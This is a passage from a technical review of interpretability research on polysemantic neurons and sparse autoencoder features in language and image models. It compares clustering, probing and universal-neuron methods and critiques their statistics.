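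The polysemanticity scores showed no consistent trend from early to late layers. Gemma's SAE features looked the least polysemantic because their descriptions were the most similar, but those descriptions were also the least accurate. The descriptions of Llama's neurons were often hardly more similar to each other than random ones. This could be because the neurons are very polysemantic or because many of the descriptions were wrong, as an average description score of 0.52 suggests, since wrong descriptions also tend to differ. Averaging over whole excerpts may have made Llama's neurons harder to describe, because a gated neuron's positive and negative activations can cancel out.

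### A neuron that looked monosemantic

Kopf and colleagues' main example is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as "possibly monosemantic". PRISM's descriptions include these three:

| Description | Description score |
|---|---|
| Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods | 0.99 |
| Personal experiences or opinions | 0.98 |
| Indefinite articles before nouns for events, times, groups, places and objects | 0.99 |

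Kopf and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to several distinct concepts. The high scores show that all three kinds of text activate it more than the unrelated texts do, but the three may not be separate meanings. "A week" and "a hundred" are quantities that begin with an indefinite article, and people often use such phrases when describing their experiences. A neuron that fired only on "a" and "an" in certain phrases might score well on all three descriptions. One could check this by testing the neuron on personal stories and lists of numbers that contain no indefinite articles.

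One of their SAE features, from GPT-2 Small, raises the same doubt. Two of its descriptions are "a person's name containing 'ib'", which scored 0.89, and "International Business Machines (a technology company) and cystic fibrosis", which scored 0.99. "IBM" and "fibrosis" both contain the letters "ib", although the company and the disease are unrelated.

In one study, seven people described the groups for eight units and rated how similar the descriptions were. Their ratings mostly agreed with PRISM's scores. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, a participant's rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. The participants saw groups that k-means had already made, so the study supports the labelling and scoring steps but doesn't test whether the groups were the right ones.

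### Vectors from the model's own weights

An embedding model may group texts by properties that the neuron ignores. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, builds the vectors from the neuron's own calculation instead. A plain neuron computes r · x by multiplying each number in the residual stream vector x by the matching number in its reading vector r, and then adding up the products. Foote keeps the list of products before the addition and calls it the neuron embedding:

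e = (r₁x₁, r₂x₂, …, r_d x_d)

Here is an invented neuron with r = (2, 2, 0), which ignores the third dimension:

| Text | x | Neuron embedding | r · x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 5) | (6, 0, 0) | 6 |
| B | (0, 3, 5) | (0, 6, 0) | 6 |
| C | (3, 0, −5) | (6, 0, 0) | 6 |

The residual stream vectors of A and B are similar (cosine similarity 0.74), while those of A and C are dissimilar (−0.47). But the same thing activates the neuron in A and C, and something different activates it in B, so the neuron embeddings group A with C.

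Foote applied this to GPT-2 Small. For each neuron, he collected up to 100 texts that activated it to at least 75% of its maximum. He then merged groups of texts until all remaining groups were more than a set distance apart, so he did not have to choose the number of groups in advance. A neuron in layer 7 had six groups, two of which concerned numbers of events. Another neuron had two behaviours, one almost 50 times as common as the other. Someone reading only a few of its examples would probably have called it monosemantic.

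Compared with ordinary residual stream vectors, neuron embeddings reduced the median distance within groups from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between groups from 0.63 to 0.73. Tighter groups aren't necessarily more accurate, though they seemed to contain fewer errors in the examples Foote looked at.

Neuron embeddings also depend on the axes of the residual stream, which are largely arbitrary. Rotating the first two axes of the example by 45 degrees changes r to (2.83, 0, 0), A to (2.12, −2.12, 5) and B to (2.12, 2.12, 5). The activations stay the same, but A and B now both have the embedding (6, 0, 0) and would be grouped together. So a neuron could be counted as having two meanings in one set of axes and one in another, even though the model behaves identically.

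*DUNE* (2026) uses a vector that records how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to a unit's activation. It assumes that different concepts reach a unit through different earlier units. If those earlier units have their own nonlinear functions, the vector's axes are not arbitrary.

### Grouping descriptions instead of texts

NeuronScope, the system of language model agents that revises its descriptions, separates a neuron's meanings by grouping pieces of descriptions. GPT-4o first writes several long descriptions from the neuron's top-activating texts, mentioning every plausible pattern. It then splits these into single conditions, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". An embedding model turns the conditions into vectors, and the HDBSCAN algorithm finds dense groups of them, leaving out isolated ones. Liu and colleagues keep the condition nearest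 the centre of each group and reword it to raise its score.

Their example is neuron 2941 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, for which they found three groups:

- common words with deliberate changes, such as inserted characters, accents or odd capital letters, that leave the word recognisable
- highly irregular strings of letters or other characters with no recognisable word behind them
- unusual runs of vowels or consonants within a word, especially at its beginning or end

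Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that the neuron has several meanings. However, all three groups concern unusual spelling, so a single description such as "oddly spelled words" might predict the activations equally well.

Other neurons in the same layer have groups that overlap even more. For neuron 12085, the final descriptions are the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution, and the names of towns or cities in general. Each description includes the one before it, so they are one meaning at three levels of breadth. For neuron 8893, three of the six final descriptions involve the "#" symbol or the start of a comment in computer code. According to one of the long descriptions, this neuron responds to words about calculation, but no final description mentions them.

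Liu and colleagues found an average of between 4.5 and 5.5 groups per neuron in the four Llama layers they studied, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The groups are conditions that are worded differently, but their meanings may be related. The averages also cover only the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often, which may be unusually broad. HDBSCAN's default settings never put everything into a single group, so if Liu and colleagues kept them, the averages for Gemma and Qwen are close to the minimum of two.

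### Measuring how far two groups diverge

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, avoid counting. They study units in image models, not feed-forward neurons in language models. For each unit, they collect the image patches that activate it most, embed them with another model, and always divide them into two groups. If v₁ and v₂ are the sums of the vectors in the two groups, the measure is

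polysemanticity = 1 − cos(v₁, v₂)

If a unit has one meaning, both groups should contain similar patches and the measure should be close to 0. The measure is 1 if the two groups are at right angles. It is also 1 if the unit has three or more unrelated meanings, all at right angles to one another, so it reflects how different the groups are, not how many meanings there are.

Dreyer and colleagues compared the measure with human judgement by showing people a unit's 20 most activating patches and asking whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. The answers had a correlation above 0.74 with the measure, which agreed with people better than two alternatives did. This supports using the measure in place of people looking at the same patches, but people could also miss a common cause that isn't visible.

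### Comparing each score with chance

Clustering algorithms find groups even in random data, so a score means little without knowing what chance would produce. The Polysemanticity Index of Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, includes such comparisons. They applied it to ResNet-50, an image model, whose units are called channels. For each channel they embed the 50 most activating patches with the image model CLIP, divide them into two to five groups, and compute three scores:

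- Separation compares each patch's average distance a from its own group with its average distance b from the nearest other group, using (b − a) / max(a, b).
- Label agreement measures how much information the groups give about the images' class labels, scaled to between 0 and 1.
- Nameability is the difference in similarity between a group's best-matching phrase and its second-best, averaged over the groups.

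For each score, they compute the average μ and standard deviation σ of 20 random versions, and convert the real score s to

1 / (1 + e^(−(s − μ)/σ))

Each result is 0.5 if the real score equals the chance average, and approaches 1 as the real score rises above that average. The index is the product of the three results, so a channel at chance on all three has an index of 0.125.

Comparing with shuffled groups is useful for label agreement. Suppose the 50 patches come from 50 different classes and the algorithm splits them into two equal groups at random. The groups carry 1 bit of information and the labels carry log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits, so the agreement is 2 × 1 / (5.64 + 1) = 0.30. Shuffling the groups also gives 0.30, so the converted score is 0.5, which is correct for meaningless groups.

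The random versions used to assess separation are rotations of all the vectors together. A rotation doesn't change the distances between vectors, so any grouping has the same separation before and after, and the converted score should stay close to 0.5. But Gupta and Kumar report that separation alone distinguished real channels from random versions perfectly in one layer, so their code presumably did something else. A suitable baseline would be random vectors with the same average and overall spread but no groups.

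A channel that responds only to dogs can score well on nameability if "dog" is clearly the best phrase for both groups, because the score doesn't test whether the groups have different names. The score also depends on the text encoder, the part of CLIP that turns phrases into vectors. When Gupta and Kumar recomputed the nameability scores of 200 channels with a second text encoder, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was only about 0.21. Changing the number of patches also altered the index considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.42 between the rankings from 40 and 50 patches.

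A chance baseline can therefore correct for small samples and for embedding models that give high similarities to almost everything, but not for an embedding that represents the wrong properties or a cut-off that excludes one of the meanings. A score well above chance doesn't show that the groups are unrelated. Pictures of poodles and terriers may form clear groups, but a unit that responds to both may just respond to dogs.

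Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the groups affect a channel's activation. In ten high-scoring channels, they replaced the patch that activated the channel most with another patch from the same group, and the activation rose by an average of 0.15 on their scale. When they used a patch from the channel's other group, the activation fell. This is surprising because patches in both groups strongly activate the channel. The rest of the image may matter too. If so, the groups may partly reflect different surroundings.

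### How the choices change the count

The methods differ in all the main choices:

| Source | What the vectors represent | Groups allowed | Activations included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopf and colleagues | Whole text excerpts | 5 | Top 1% of excerpts |
| Foote | Products of x and r at one token | Any number | At least 75% of the maximum |
| Liu and colleagues | Parts of descriptions | Any number, usually at least 2 | Top-activating texts |
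| Dreyer and colleagues | Image patches | 2 | Top-activating patches |
| Gupta and Kumar | Image patches | 2 to 5 | Top 50 patches |

The cut-off alone can change the count, even if the clustering is perfect. Take again the invented neuron with an activation of 9 on 200 excerpts of chess commentary, 5 on 20,000 hotel reviews and 4 on 5,000 tax forms. Suppose the corpus has a million excerpts and the neuron is silent on the rest:

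| Excerpts included | What they contain | Meanings found |
|---|---|---|
| The top 20 | Chess | 1 |
| At least 75% of the maximum | Chess | 1 |
| The top 1% | Chess and hotels | 2 |
| At least 40% of the maximum | Chess, hotels and tax | 3 |

Rare meanings are easy to miss in a small sample. If a neuron's common meaning outnumbers its rare one by 50 to 1, as it does for one of Foote's neurons, 20 randomly chosen activating texts have only a one in three chance of including the rare meaning. PRISM's 1,000 excerpts would include it about 20 times, but k-means might still split the common meaning into five clusters and group the rare examples with one of them.

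Averaging the activation over an excerpt also affects which meanings appear. A neuron that reaches 10 on one token of a 512-token excerpt and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.02. If it instead reaches 0.5 on every tenth token and 0 on the rest, the average is 0.05. PRISM therefore favours weak but frequent activations over a single strong one.

### Separate groups with a common cause

Embeddings of whole texts mostly represent the subject, so grouping by embedding can separate texts in which a neuron responds to the same feature of a single token. The texts that activate the Llama neuron for the spelling pattern in "stab", "LAB" and "НАБ" would be split into groups for business, software and astronomy. PRISM's labelling step can correct some of these errors, because Gemini is shown which tokens are active. If a neuron responds to commas, its five groups might concern five subjects, but all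 five descriptions should mention commas, so the neuron would correctly look monosemantic.

The opposite error, in which a polysemantic neuron looks monosemantic, is harder to correct. If a neuron responds to both commas and dates, and both are common in every subject, each of the five groups will contain both. All five descriptions may then be "commas and dates", and their high similarity would suggest that the neuron has a single meaning.

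*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests whether groups are distinguishable. A Claude model sees ten texts from each of two groups for the same neuron, then decides which group another text belongs to. Several clustering methods did similarly well on 50 randomly chosen neurons. The test is a useful minimum requirement, but groups can pass it while sharing a single meaning. For example, texts about Mondays and texts about Fridays would pass even if the neuron responds to days of the week.

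Grouping can also mistake several uses of one word for several concepts, or several concepts for uses of one word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined pairs of inputs that activate neurons flagged as polysemantic by standard scores, and found that about 57% of the pairs shared a word form.

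## Telling a shared word from a shared concept

A neuron that fires on "bank" in an article about lending and again in a description of a river looks polysemantic, but it may only be detecting the word. Those two texts can't settle the matter. A researcher also needs texts that express each meaning in other words, as these three invented neurons show:

| Text | Word detector | Lending neuron | Polysemantic neuron |
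|---|---|---|---|
| "bank", about lending | fires | fires | fires |
| "bank", about a river | fires | silent | fires |
| "lender" | silent | fires | fires |
| "riverside" | silent | silent | fires |

The word detector and the polysemantic neuron differ only in the last two rows. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) argue that standard measures do not distinguish the two, and that much of what researchers call polysemanticity is sensitivity to words.

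### Same word or same meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of 1960s English texts in which people have labelled the sense of each word. They chose two clearly different senses of each word and paired sentences in four ways, for example:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lending) twice | "bank" (lending) and "bank" (river) |
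| Different word | "bank" (lending) and "lender" | "bank" (lending) and "giraffe" |

They recorded the activations of a layer's feed-forward neurons at the chosen word and measured the overlap between two sentences as the cosine similarity of these activations. They did this in nine models, from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to LLaMA-2-70B.

In every model, two sentences that used the same word with different meanings overlapped more than two that used different words with the same meaning. The average overlaps in LLaMA-2-70B were 0.117 and 0.076. Pairs that shared both word and meaning overlapped most, and pairs that shared neither usually overlapped least. Counting shared active neurons gave the same order, although this count treats half of the neurons as active in every sentence. The main result also held in the three models tested on Wikipedia text.

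To express the difference as one number, Ait Hou and Hwa divide it by the full range of overlaps:

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both − neither)

R is 0 if the word and the meaning matter equally, and 1 if only the word matters. If a shared word adds L to the overlap and a shared meaning adds S, then R = (L − S) / (L + S), and the word's share of the total is (1 + R) / 2. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from 87% to about 65%. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average R of 0.45 gives a share of just over 70%. These shares assume that the two effects add together, which is less certain in LLaMA-2-70B because all its overlaps are small.

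Part of this result is inevitable. A model starts with the same vector for "bank" whatever the word means, and only the surrounding text can separate the senses. R is already 0.71 for GPT-2 when computed from these starting vectors alone. Ait Hou and Hwa stress that R is higher in the first layer (0.74), but it falls to 0.63 by the second, so the network mostly reduces the word's influence rather than creating it.

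GPT-2 also processes text from left to right, so at "bank" in "the bank of the river", it has not yet processed "river" and its neurons could hardly respond to the right sense. BERT uses context from both directions, and its R is even lower, at 0.21. However, Ait Hou and Hwa found no significant correlation between R and the word's position in the sentence, which suggests that missing context is not the main explanation.

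Overlap can also be high when the model distinguishes two senses well. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared residual stream vectors for the same word in two senses. In GPT-2, the average cosine distance between them rose to 0.215 in the middle layers and fell to 0.167 in the late layers, while the next-token predictions the vectors implied kept diverging. When Scott and colleagues swapped the two vectors in a late layer, about 96% of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the other sense. A small difference between vectors can therefore have a large effect, and the same may be true of neurons.

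Ait Hou and Hwa also tried to remove the influence of the word. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activations on its synonyms from those on the word itself, then found the main directions among the 62 resulting vectors. In GPT-2, removing 20 directions reduced the gap in overlap between same-word pairs and synonym pairs from 0.119 to 0.047, and removing 50 reversed it. But 50 directions account for most of the variation possible among 62 vectors, so the reversal is weak evidence unless it also occurs for words that were not used to find the directions. The paper also reports that overlap rose for same-word pairs and fell for synonym pairs. That would have widened the gap, so some of these figures must have the wrong sign.

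### Neurons that ignore the sense

Overlap describes a whole layer. To classify single neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa compared each neuron's average activations on the two senses of a word:

selectivity = |μ_A − μ_B| / σ

Here σ is the typical spread of the activations within one sense. A neuron is sense-selective if this value exceeds 2, and sense-blind if the value is below 0.5 and the neuron is more active than the median. In every layer of GPT-2, fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective.

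Word-form detectors are neurons whose activation is steady across all sentences containing a given word and clearly different on other words. They were identified separately, without using the sense labels. In GPT-2, 67.3% of them were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective.

The first figure may even be too low, because the dataset has only about ten sentences per sense. With so few, a neuron whose activation didn't depend on the sense would score above 0.5 more than a quarter of the time by chance. The 0.1% figure is less informative, because requiring a steady activation across all of a word's sentences tends to exclude neurons that respond differently to its senses.

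Ait Hou and Hwa then trained probes to identify a word's sense from each group of neurons. The probes were right 91.1% of the time with sense-selective neurons, 68.9% with random neurons and 41.9% with sense-blind neurons. With all three groups, probes identified the word itself about 85% of the time. The result for random neurons suggests that information about the sense is spread well beyond the few selective ones.

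The contrast between the other two groups is probably exaggerated. A score below 50% would be expected if the researchers chose the neurons and tested the probes on the same sentences. Sense-blind neurons chosen this way would have nearly equal averages for the two senses, so holding out a test sentence would shift the average for its own sense away from it and push the probe towards the wrong answer. The same procedure would make the selective neurons look better than they are. On a separate set of 20 ambiguous nouns, where Ait Hou and Hwa grouped the neurons differently, sense-blind neurons identified the sense 83.6% of the time, compared with 88.3% for all neurons and 89.8% for the most selective quarter.

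Ablation tests whether the model uses these neurons. For 53 words in GPT-2, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of 142 neurons from each group with their averages and measured the change in perplexity on sentences with each sense. Specificity is the difference between the two changes, ignoring its sign:

| | Neurons selective for sense A | Neurons selective for sense B | Sense-blind neurons | Random neurons |
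|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change on sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change on sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The two selective groups have an average specificity of 1.59, which is 6.6 times that of the sense-blind group. Most of that average comes from sense B. Ablating random neurons changed perplexity on sense A more than ablating the neurons selective for sense A did, though in the opposite direction, so the result for sense A is hard to distinguish from noise.

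When the model was tested on picking the right sense of a word, ablating selective neurons lowered its accuracy by 8 percentage points from 73%, while ablating sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than one point. This difference is smaller in larger models. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating selective neurons changed the output distribution 3 to 5 times as much as ablating the other groups, but in models with 12 or 13 billion parameters, it changed the distribution only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

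A more basic limit is that selectivity can't distinguish the polysemantic neuron in the first table from the word detector, because it compares only sentences that contain the word. The polysemantic neuron responds equally to both senses of "bank", so it would count as sense-blind too.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Ait Hou and Hwa studied the sparse autoencoder features that often fire on a given word in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. They found that, on average across words, 18–36% of these features were sense-blind. Quadrupling the number of features in GPT-2's autoencoder, from about 32,000 to 128,000, hardly changed the percentage.

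They take this as evidence that the features represent word forms, but their main example suggests otherwise. One feature is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell", and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. These words have no form in common. The feature might respond to some grammatical property or to almost anything. Either way, it would be sense-blind for "bank" simply because it doesn't depend on the word's meaning.

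Features that respond to just one word seem to be rare. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched a different set of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small. A feature passed their test if one word and its variants filled at least 60% of its 20 top-activating tokens and the highest activation was well above the second highest. Only 364 of about 295,000 features passed. Since so few did, most of the 3 to 10 sense-blind features that Ait Hou and Hwa found per word probably respond to other words too.

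Sparse autoencoders do separate a word's senses to some extent. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences containing the same word, which had different meanings in half of the pairs. In those pairs, the feature activations were further apart than GPT-2's own activations. This is compatible with the 18–36%, because a word can activate some features that depend on its sense and others that don't. Distance alone is a poor test, though, because a good autoencoder must also activate the same feature when the meaning stays the same. Minegishi and colleagues also measured how often the most active feature differed between two senses, and an autoencoder with random activations got the best possible score because its top feature nearly always differs.

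### Whether a word detector is monosemantic

A neuron that detects the word "bank" responds to one concept if a word can be a concept, but to two if only meanings can. Cho and colleagues take the first view and treat features for single words as the clearest cases of monosemanticity. Ait Hou and Hwa also call such features monosemantic, but for a word form rather than a concept.

The second view is more useful for explaining the network. "Fires on the word 'bank'" is a short, accurate description that predicts the neuron's activations on new text. A language model also has to process spelling, grammar and fixed phrases, where the identity of a word can matter more than its meaning.

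Some word detectors also have a role that doesn't depend on the word's sense. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for neurons in Meta's OPT models that fire almost every time one of a few tokens appears and almost never otherwise. The tokens were mostly variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". More than 80% of these neurons push the residual stream away from the tokens they detect. Voita and colleagues suggest that this removes information about the current word to make room for predicting the next. That role would be the same for either sense of "bank".

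But amplifying a neuron that detects the word "bank" to make a model talk about finance might also make it talk about rivers. Ait Hou and Hwa tested a related problem using ROME, a method that changes a model's weights to alter a particular fact. They tried to change the prediction for one sense of a word without disturbing the other. Restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised their selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540, a statistically significant but small improvement.

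### How much polysemanticity it explains

Ait Hou and Hwa found that about 57% of the input pairs for neurons flagged as polysemantic share a word form. This seems to conflict with another of their results. When they corrected the polysemanticity scores for word form, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 of GPT-2 were no longer flagged, and the average across layers was 10.4%.

The figures measure different things, because a neuron can have many same-word pairs and still respond to unrelated words. Suppose it fires on 14 sentences with "bank" and 6 with "violin". Of the 190 possible sentence pairs, 91 share "bank" and 15 share "violin", so 56% share one of the two words. The neuron is still polysemantic, because the two words are unrelated.

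The 57% figure also applies only to ambiguous words, and the researchers chose sentences in which those words recur. In ordinary text, two passages that activate a neuron would share the activating word less often. The correction adjusts only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word, so Ait Hou and Hwa regard its result as a lower bound. The true share of wrongly flagged neurons could be well above 10%, but their evidence doesn't show that it is a majority.

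Voita and colleagues found 5,351 strict word detectors in the largest model they studied, which has 66 billion parameters. That is about 0.2% of the model's neurons, but they searched only the first half of the layers, and their criterion excludes any neuron with a second use.

Shared words also can't explain the most striking examples of polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which have hardly any words in common.

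### What a measurement has to control for

To separate words from meanings, a researcher has to vary each while holding the other fixed. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They first inserted a few of each feature's top-activating tokens, such as "wait", into text without any reasoning, and 45–90% of the features responded, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features, they had a language model paraphrase the reasoning passages that activated each one most, looking for versions that kept the meaning but no longer activated the feature. No feature met all their criteria for representing reasoning.

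The same two tests would work for a "bank" neuron. If it fires on "bank" in an unrelated sense, it isn't specific to lending. If it also stays silent on "lender" and "credit union", it is probably a word detector. If it instead fires on those terms and on "riverside", it is polysemantic by input. In a model that reads from left to right, the text that fixes the sense must come before "bank". The researcher should also choose neurons on one set of sentences, test them on another, and include random neurons for comparison.

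Scores based on groups of texts need a similar check. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its test of sparse autoencoder features. A feature passes if at least six of ten strongly activating passages, all from different documents, share a concept, and no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase or repeated punctuation, is enough to explain its activity. In a standard autoencoder for Qwen3.5-9B, 17.2% of features passed, compared with 34.8% in one trained on averages over longer passages. The failed features aren't all word detectors, since features with no recognisable pattern also fail.

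## Which neurons specialise, and where in the network

A researcher can start from a concept, such as French text, and search the whole model for a neuron that responds to it, instead of describing neurons one by one. Such surveys have found neurons that respond to concepts ranging from single letters to JavaScript code. The best-known surveys studied small models from before 2024, and newer work has revised some of their conclusions.

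### Probes that read only a few neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used sparse probes. An ordinary probe can read every neuron in a layer, so it may detect French even if no single neuron does. A sparse probe can read only k neurons. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect examples that have the feature and examples that don't, such as French and non-French texts.
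2. Find the neurons whose average activations differ most between the two groups, and narrow them down to k.
3. Fit a weight c_i for each chosen neuron and a constant b, so that the probe answers "yes" when b + Σ c_i a_i is above zero.
4. Test the probe on new examples.

The usual score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right, and recall R is the share of examples with the feature that the probe finds.

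When k = 1, the probe is a cut-off on one neuron's activation. A high F1 shows that this neuron alone can separate the two groups of examples. A low F1 is harder to interpret, because the concept might be spread over several polysemantic neurons, or it might be a combination of simpler concepts that each have their own neuron. If a model had separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer", a probe would need k = 3 to detect living female soccer players, although none of the three neurons is polysemantic.

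Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for over 100 features in ten categories, including natural languages, programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people.

### Word sequences in the early layers

Researchers looked for neurons that fire on a compound word, such as "social security", but not when either of its words is paired with a different one. They tested 21 compounds and found many neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences.

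One of these neurons, in the 70-million-parameter model, fires on "prime factors" and "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant"), among other things. Its top-activating texts show little of this variety. In 16 of the top 20 from a sample of 10 billion tokens, it fired on part of a German word beginning with "Schönhe".

The model can still recognise a phrase by combining several such neurons. Here are three invented ones:

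| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| "prime factors" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| "olive oil" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| "hot dog" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other sequence they observed. Each neuron responds more strongly to something else, but only "social security" activates all three. This arrangement suits word sequences because only one two-word sequence can end at any given token, so two of them never activate the same neurons at once.

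The evidence that this is typical of early layers is less direct. In an idealised model of the arrangement, neurons need large input weights and strongly negative biases so that they activate only when the input matches well. The first quarter of the layers in the Pythia models showed this pattern much more than the rest.

### The French neuron

Neurons that respond to the general context of a passage seemed much less polysemantic, and most of them were in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe one that fires almost only on French text, one for US patent documents and one for the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but the Go neuron fires on it only in Go code.

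Setting one of these neurons to zero worsened the model's predictions in the neuron's own context and hardly affected them in other contexts. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, zeroing a single neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average. In the largest, which has about 524,000, it raised the error by only 0.2%. The larger model probably has other neurons that serve a similar function, so a neuron can specialise in French without the model depending on it.

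Even the French neuron fires on French names in English text. Gurnee and colleagues think it is probably monosemantic but say this is extremely difficult to prove, because a proof would require defining exactly what counts as French and ruling out every rare second meaning.

As the models grew, single neurons became better at detecting programming languages and facts about people, but their detection of parts of speech and compound words changed little. For some simple features, such as text in capital letters, the smallest models had the best single neurons. A larger model may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, so no one neuron covers all capitals.

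### High scores for the wrong feature

A probe's score also depends on which examples without the feature are used to test it. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which are rare in a random sample of other text and so did little to lower the score.

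Suppose a hypothetical neuron fires on 95% of title tokens and 0.5% of all other tokens. Its F1 is 0.97 in a test with equal numbers of each. But if titles make up 0.3% of the tokens in ordinary text, only 36% of the neuron's activations there fall on titles.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found the same problem in newer models, using 1,500 two-word phrases. The best single neuron for each phrase had an average AUC of 0.988, where AUC is the probability that a random example with the phrase activates the neuron more than a random example without it. But the text that activated the chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. If a phrase occurs once in a million tokens, an AUC of 0.988 on ordinary text means that, on average, about 12,000 other tokens activate the neuron more strongly than the phrase does. This supports the 2023 finding that single neurons in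 standard models rarely specialise in one word sequence. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, the top text contained the phrase more often, 20.1% of the time.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, also report better results for mixture-of-experts models. They probed 12 models for 58 concepts and took the best layer or expert for each concept. Single neurons often did poorly in standard (dense) models, but in mixture-of-experts models they often did almost as well as larger groups of neurons, especially when the router picks only a small fraction of the experts for each token.

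Part of this advantage may come from the method. For each expert, Herbst and colleagues used only the tokens the router sent to it. If 95% of those tokens have the feature, a probe that always predicts the feature gets an F1 of 0.97 without using any neuron's activation, unless the researchers rebalance the examples. Searching a model with thousands of experts also makes it more likely that some score high by chance, especially when the test sets are small. With 5,000 tokens per concept and a router that picks 6% of the experts, an average expert would receive about 300 tokens, with only 75 in the test set.

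### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Researchers can survey neurons without choosing concepts in advance by looking for neurons that reappear when a model is retrained. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT2-medium that differed only in their random starting weights. They expected recurring neurons to be monosemantic more often than others.

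They ran all five models on the same 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first model, they found the highest correlation between its activations and those of any neuron in each other model. Some correlation would appear by chance, so they also computed the highest correlation with random mixtures of that model's neurons. The score for neuron i is the average difference over the four other models:

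excess_i = (1/4) Σ_m (best correlation with a neuron in model m − best correlation with a random mixture in model m)

They called a neuron universal if this exceeded 0.5, a threshold they say has no principled basis. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small.

Most of the universal neurons they examined had a clear interpretation. These are the main families that respond to words, grammar or position:

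| Family | What activates the neurons | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | A particular word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Previous-token | The token before the current one, such as a comma | Mostly layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The token's position in the text | Mostly the first three layers |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms and so on | Throughout the network |

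The single-token family includes neurons that fire on individual letters and, more weakly, on words that begin with those letters. Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters. Other universal neurons respond to topics, such as medicine or places in Canada.

In later layers, almost all the universal neurons had clear effects on the prediction of the next token. Some raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower it. Neurons that raise probabilities become more common after about the middle of the network, but those that lower them suddenly outnumber them at the very end. The suppressing neurons fire more often when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. They may be correcting predictions that are too confident, a role that would be hard to guess from their top-activating texts alone.

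The follow-up *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked five GPT-2 models during training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers. Over 80% of them were still universal at later stages. Ablating them significantly raised prediction error, so they are more than a by-product of the matching procedure.

Gurnee and colleagues take the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are usually the wrong unit to study. But a neuron can be monosemantic without recurring across models. One model might have a neuron for all cars while another has separate neurons for vans and taxis, and the correlations between them could be too low for them to count as universal. A universal neuron can also be polysemantic. Many had near-duplicates within the same model, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these may respond to the same common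 feature while each also responds to a different set of rare ones.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some specialised neurons have no topic. Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium with very large weights but almost no direct effect on the relative scores of the possible next tokens. They called it an entropy neuron because changing its activation changes how evenly the model spreads probability over those tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained how such neurons work.

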